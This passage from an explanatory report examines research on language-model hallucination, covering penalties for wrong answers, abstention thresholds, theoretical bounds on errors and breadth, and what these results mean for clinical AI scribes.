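Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helps when the stated penalty is zero, though GPT-5's score rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so in this case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

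At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means fewer than 90% of a model's answers, excluding abstentions, were right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. SimpleQA contains obscure general questions, so the models may be less overconfident about common medical ones.

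### Whether models follow a stated penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports an earlier test in which 11 leading models were told that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The questions came from school mathematics, graduate-level science and MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. At a penalty of 100, the models should have answered only when they were more than 99% sure. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong.

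The models in the *Nature* experiment responded more, possibly because they were newer or because SimpleQA's obscure questions made the gaps in their knowledge more obvious. The wording may also matter, because Kalai and colleagues gave the models the required confidence level, whereas a model given only the penalty has to work out the threshold.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that suggesting abstention in the prompt affected how often they abstained far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by less than one percentage point.

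The models' poor estimates of their own confidence are only part of the explanation. In another test, Moon gave the models an answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. Larger models may well do better, but a hospital can't assume that a model follows a stated threshold just because it abstains often.

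Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was correct, converted that judgement into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer below the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold never reduces the number of withheld answers. But when Moon based the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to another, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than offering the model the option to abstain. A hospital would therefore need to base the conversion on questions like those its staff ask.

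Another option is to penalize wrong answers during training. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, much as Baichuan penalized false claims. On difficult mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, although the model then abstained on 34% of the problems. Training on one set of medical exam questions produced a similar trade-off, which carried over to MedQA.

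This is better evidence for the incentive account than Naboulsi's study, because the researchers changed the reward and the guessing changed with it. But it does not show that public leaderboards caused the guessing in commercial models.

The penalty also needs careful adjustment. In an experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adapt to the penalty stated in the prompt, its behavior changed only slightly as the penalty changed. A developer may therefore have to train a separate model for high-risk uses.

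### Abstention as a route to zero

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their 2025 preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. This does not contradict the diagonal argument, in which "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer.

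OpenAI's summary adds that recognizing the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model with a little knowledge has to determine whether it is enough to answer. The summary also states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. If a patient is unconscious and has no medical record, no model can determine the patient's allergies, so the only safe reply is that they are unknown.

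In the Live Science article, Wei Xing objects that users want confident answers and would soon leave ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Xing calls that figure a conservative estimate based on the paper, but the paper doesn't estimate how often a chatbot would have to abstain, and its 20% figure for birthdays is only an example. Xing also argues that estimating confidence takes more computing power, and the consistency check does need three calls to the model instead of one.

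Xing accepts that both drawbacks are worth tolerating in medical diagnosis, where an error is much more serious. Clinicians can also make better use of an abstention than most people can, because they can ask the patient again or look the answer up. But a commercial tool that abstains too often may still lose customers to one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues also recognise that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A doctor who asks about a dose doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. The tool's maker could put a confidence threshold in the standing instructions, but it would have to choose one number for questions with very different risks. Moon's results also suggest that the model might not follow the threshold.

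Clinical notes need much stricter thresholds than single answers. If a note contains 30 claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the note has only a 4% chance of being free of errors. For nine in ten notes to be free of errors, each claim would need about a 99.65% chance of being right, which corresponds to a penalty of about 280.

No finite penalty guarantees an error rate of zero. With a penalty of 99,999, a model should answer only when it is more than 99.999% sure. That would still allow up to one error in 100,000 answers, the rate that Pieces advertised for severe hallucinations. The model's confidence would also have to be accurate at that level, and confirming this would take about 300,000 answers without an error. The system with the database and calculator avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate confidence. It makes no false statements as long as every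 entry is correct and current, but it cannot answer clinicians' questions that fall outside the database and calculator.

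## What a model gives up by never inventing

A program that answers every question with "I don't know" never states an invented fact, but it would be useless in a clinic. The same is true of a language model that can only write "I am a language model", an example from *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024).

A tool that only copies approved text is more useful. Suppose a hospital's tool can answer only by copying whole sentences from a medicines guide the hospital has approved. The tool can't make up a drug or a dose, but it can still mislead a doctor who asks how to start metformin in a patient with severe kidney disease. It could copy the starting dose of metronidazole, an antibiotic with a similar name. It could copy "Start with 500 mg once a day" and omit the next sentence, which warns against metformin in severe kidney disease. Or it could copy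 "Keep the usual dose", which in the guide refers to patients with mild kidney disease.

Each sentence is correct where it appears in the guide, but "Keep the usual dose" is false as an answer to the doctor's question. Copying therefore prevents invented sentences but not false answers. Similarly, a scribe that copied only the clinician's first mention of the thumb spica from a transcript would quote accurately and still record the wrong splint.

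A copying tool also can't answer questions that the guide doesn't cover, or turn a patient's words into a clinical summary. Both tasks require writing sentences that nobody has approved.

### Going beyond the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine what happens when a model makes statements that are absent from its training data. They call this innovation, and the innovation rate is the probability that an output is such a statement. They assume that all the training data are true, so a model that only repeats them can't hallucinate. A model that innovates almost certainly does, under two further assumptions:

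- Facts are sparse, meaning that only a small share of all plausible statements are true.
- The training data favour no unseen fact, so every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

If K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (δ × |U|))

Suppose there are at most 1,000 facts and one million unseen statements, so each unseen statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. With δ at 0.05, the term in brackets is 1 − 1,000/50,000, or 0.98. If a tenth of the model's output is new, there is at least a 95% chance that its hallucination rate is 9.8% or more.

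A second bound is much lower but holds with a probability of at least 99.9% in this example. It puts the hallucination rate at no less than the innovation rate divided by K + 1, or about 0.01%. To prove it, Das and Srivastava consider how the model divides its probability among unseen statements:

- If no single statement gets more than 1/1,001 of the total, the true ones can get at most 1,000/1,001 between them. At least 1/1,001 goes to false statements.
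- If one statement gets more than 1/1,001, that statement has at least a 99.9% chance of being false.

The bound based on facts that appear only once in training doesn't constrain a badly calibrated model, but these two bounds apply regardless of calibration. A model can avoid them only by never innovating.

Das and Srivastava also trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely matched the share that a human and four language models judged not to be reviews. This is weak evidence about false facts, because the judges decided only whether a text could be a review.

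The second assumption is more doubtful, because training data often make some unseen statements much more likely than others. Das and Srivastava allow for this by letting an unseen statement be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, which replaces K in the first formula with r × K. In the example, a statement that follows with certainty from the training data is at least 1,000 times as likely to be true as the average one, so r must be at least 1,000, which is large enough to make the bound disappear.

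A transcript also makes some statements much more likely than others. Most sentences in a clinical note are new to the model, since the consultation took place after training, but the transcript shows which ones are true. The second assumption therefore fails for anything the transcript records clearly, though it still roughly holds for gaps in the recording. When the audited scribe named a patient "Gemzar", for example, little in the recording favored any particular name. Facts also remain sparse, because most plausible statements about a patient are false.

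### When memory is too small for the facts

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has seen every fact in training and can treat everything else as false, so it only has to remember which statements it has seen. They prove that if the model's memory is too small for this, the best way to use it is to accept some false statements with high confidence.

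A Bloom filter, a kind of compressed list that dates from 1970, works in a similar way. It is a row of switches that are all off at first. To store an entry, the software uses a formula to pick several switches and turns them on. To check an entry, it looks at the switches the formula picks for that entry. If any of them is off, the entry isn't on the list. If they are all on, the filter accepts the entry, although other entries may have turned on those switches. The filter therefore never rejects a stored entry, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't on the list.

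Suppose a hospital has to store 10,000 valid batch numbers, each with 13 digits. An exact list needs about 31 bits (0s or 1s) per number. With only 10 bits per number, a list that accepts every valid number must also accept at least about one in 1,024 of the invalid ones, which is nearly 10 billion of the ten trillion possible numbers.

The list can accept fewer invalid numbers if it also rejects some valid ones. With 10 bits per number, Guo and Li's formula gives these limits:

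| Valid numbers rejected | Invalid numbers accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10% | About 1 in 3,200 |
| 50% | About 1 in 4 million |
| All | None |

In a language model, rejecting a valid number corresponds to forgetting a fact or abstaining when the model could have answered.

Guo and Li consider a model with too little memory that estimates the probability of each statement and receives the usual logarithmic penalty for errors. They prove that its best strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence and most false statements a confidence of zero, but to give the remaining false statements exactly the same confidence as the facts. Even a strict threshold can't separate these false statements from the facts.

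Guo and Li trained small models to recognise a set of 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Many strings outside the set scored near zero, but some scored as high as those in it. In the model with one parameter per string, the scores carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates. When the training put more weight on recognising strings in the set, the models also accepted more strings from outside it.

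They then fine-tuned an existing language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). The results were 14–22% above the minimum. The model's earlier training helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off.

Guo and Li also conclude that eliminating false acceptances would take unlimited memory, but this applies only as the number of possible statements grows without limit. In the batch-number example, 31 bits per number are enough. Many medical facts follow patterns, so a model can store them more compactly than random numbers.

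Limited memory could explain some of the failures on invented terms such as the Dellmore sign, but not most of GPT-5's, because one added instruction prevented those without giving the model any more memory.

A model that has the transcript doesn't need to store the patient's dose in its weights, so the assumption of limited memory doesn't hold for the dose. Guo and Li make the same point about retrieval. The assumption still holds when a scribe has to judge whether a drug name in the transcript is real. Real drug names are also sparse among the plausible names that speech recognition might produce.

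### New statements that are always true

A model can sometimes go beyond its examples without inventing anything. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a program that is given a list of possible sets of true statements but isn't told which set is the real one. As in the detection theorem by Karbasi and colleagues, the program receives true examples one at a time and no labelled errors. After each example, it must make a true statement that wasn't among the examples so far. It succeeds if it eventually stops making errors.

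Suppose a clinic holds sessions at a regular interval indefinitely. If the program is given sessions in weeks 3 and 10, it can safely add weeks 17, 24, 31 and so on. These are correct whether the clinic holds sessions every week or every seven weeks, so the program doesn't need to determine which.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some program succeeds for every countable collection of possible truths, meaning any that fits on a numbered list, as long as each contains infinitely many statements. The program works as follows:

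1. It considers a growing part of the list and rules out every candidate that lacks one of the examples.
2. It looks for remaining candidates that fit entirely inside every earlier remaining candidate.
3. It takes the last of these and makes a new statement from it.

The real truth eventually passes the test in step 2 and keeps passing it. Any later candidate that passes must be a subset of the real truth, so all its statements are true. But the program cannot detect when it has reached this point, and the theorem sets no general limit on how many errors it makes before then.

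This result is consistent with the innovation theorem because the possible truths have patterns that make some unseen statements more likely than others. It is also consistent with the diagonal argument, which is about a model that must answer every question correctly, whereas this program can choose which true statement to make. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the result to prompts, provided that every possible truth contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt.

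### Breadth and error

The program may avoid errors by leaving out much of the truth. If the clinic opens every week, a program that lists only weeks 17, 24, 31 and so on covers one future session in seven. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their method can cover less and less of the truth, and asked whether this was unavoidable.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a program usually can't both avoid all errors and have full breadth, which is the ability to make every true statement that isn't among its examples. Suppose a clinic's records show weekly sessions from week 0 onwards. If the program treats week 0 as the clinic's first week, it leaves out any earlier sessions, and records of these may keep turning up, each a week older than the last. If it treats the clinic as having always been open, it describes sessions that never happened if there was in fact a first week.

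More generally, if a program could make every true statement and no false ones, we could use it to identify which of the possible sets of true statements is the real one. For most collections of possible sets, true examples alone aren't enough to identify the real one. Kalavasis and colleagues prove the result for a broad class of programs, including models that write one token at a time.

A program can achieve full breadth without errors for every countable collection if it also receives false statements labelled as false. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as support for post-training with human feedback. Baichuan's penalty for refuted claims provides similar information, if its checker labels the claims correctly.

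*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines, so that the program has to make the more plausible statements earlier, just as a doctor who asks about a drug's side effects usually wants the common ones first. The paper proves that a program whose errors eventually stop can't be guaranteed to make any fixed share of the true statements on time, however generous the deadlines.

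A program that never stops making errors can do better, even if its error rate falls towards zero. It can guarantee half of the true statements, provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a statement's place in the order. No program can guarantee more than half, because the examples may use up the other half.

In note writing, the model has the transcript as its source, so it doesn't have to work out the truth from a few examples. Copying the whole transcript would avoid both omissions and inventions. A summary has to leave things out, but Tortus's experiments with fixed data fields showed that reducing omissions need not increase hallucinations. The trade-off remains for inferences, because a scribe that recorded only what people said would leave out "diabetes" when the conversation covered only metformin and HbA1c.

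### Tasks that force errors

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies tasks in which errors never stop. The program must make a statement on every turn, and its hallucination rate is the long-run share of turns on which it fails to make a new true statement.

One task uses a path through a branching tree, with a box of statements at each fork. If one statement in a box is true, they all are, so a program that has seen one example from a box can safely output the rest. Once every statement in the box has appeared as an example, the program has to guess which branch comes next, and an adversary can choose a different one.

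The first box contains one statement, the second two, the third three, and so on. The adversary can force one error per box, or 10 errors in the first 55 turns (18%) but only 100 in the first 5,050 (2%). The errors never stop, but their rate falls towards zero. If every box instead contains five statements and each fork has enough branches, the adversary can force an error on every fifth turn.

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every rate above zero, some task allows that rate but no lower one. The tasks therefore form a ranking:

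| Task | Errors the program can't avoid |
|---|---|
| Any countable collection of possible truths | Finitely many |
| Boxes that keep growing | Infinitely many, at a rate that falls to zero |
| Boxes of five statements | 20% of turns |
| The truth can be any infinite set of whole numbers | Every turn |

In the last task, the adversary always chooses a number larger than any that has come up so far, so the program never names a correct number in advance.

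Accepting more errors doesn't always increase breadth. For every hallucination rate above zero and every breadth up to one half, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a task in which a program can achieve that rate and breadth but can't improve either by worsening the other.

A low rate per turn can also mislead if the program repeats itself, because it could make one true statement many times while most of its distinct statements were false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study programs that cannot repeat a statement, and find a similar ranking.

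Every task below the first row of the table has too many possible truths to fit on a numbered list, even an infinite one. All the truths that someone could describe in a finite text would fit on such a list, so these tasks must include truths that nobody could fully describe. The forced rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a clinical tool must err.

The rates also depend on the program having to make a statement on every turn. In the task with boxes of five, the program can detect when it has run out of safe statements. If it were allowed to output "I don't know", it would avoid all the errors by doing so on at most about one turn in five.

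A transcript removes most of an AI scribe's need to guess, because it records what was said in the consultation. The scribe still has to guess if its template requires an entry about allergies and the patient's answer is inaudible, unless the template also accepts "not known".
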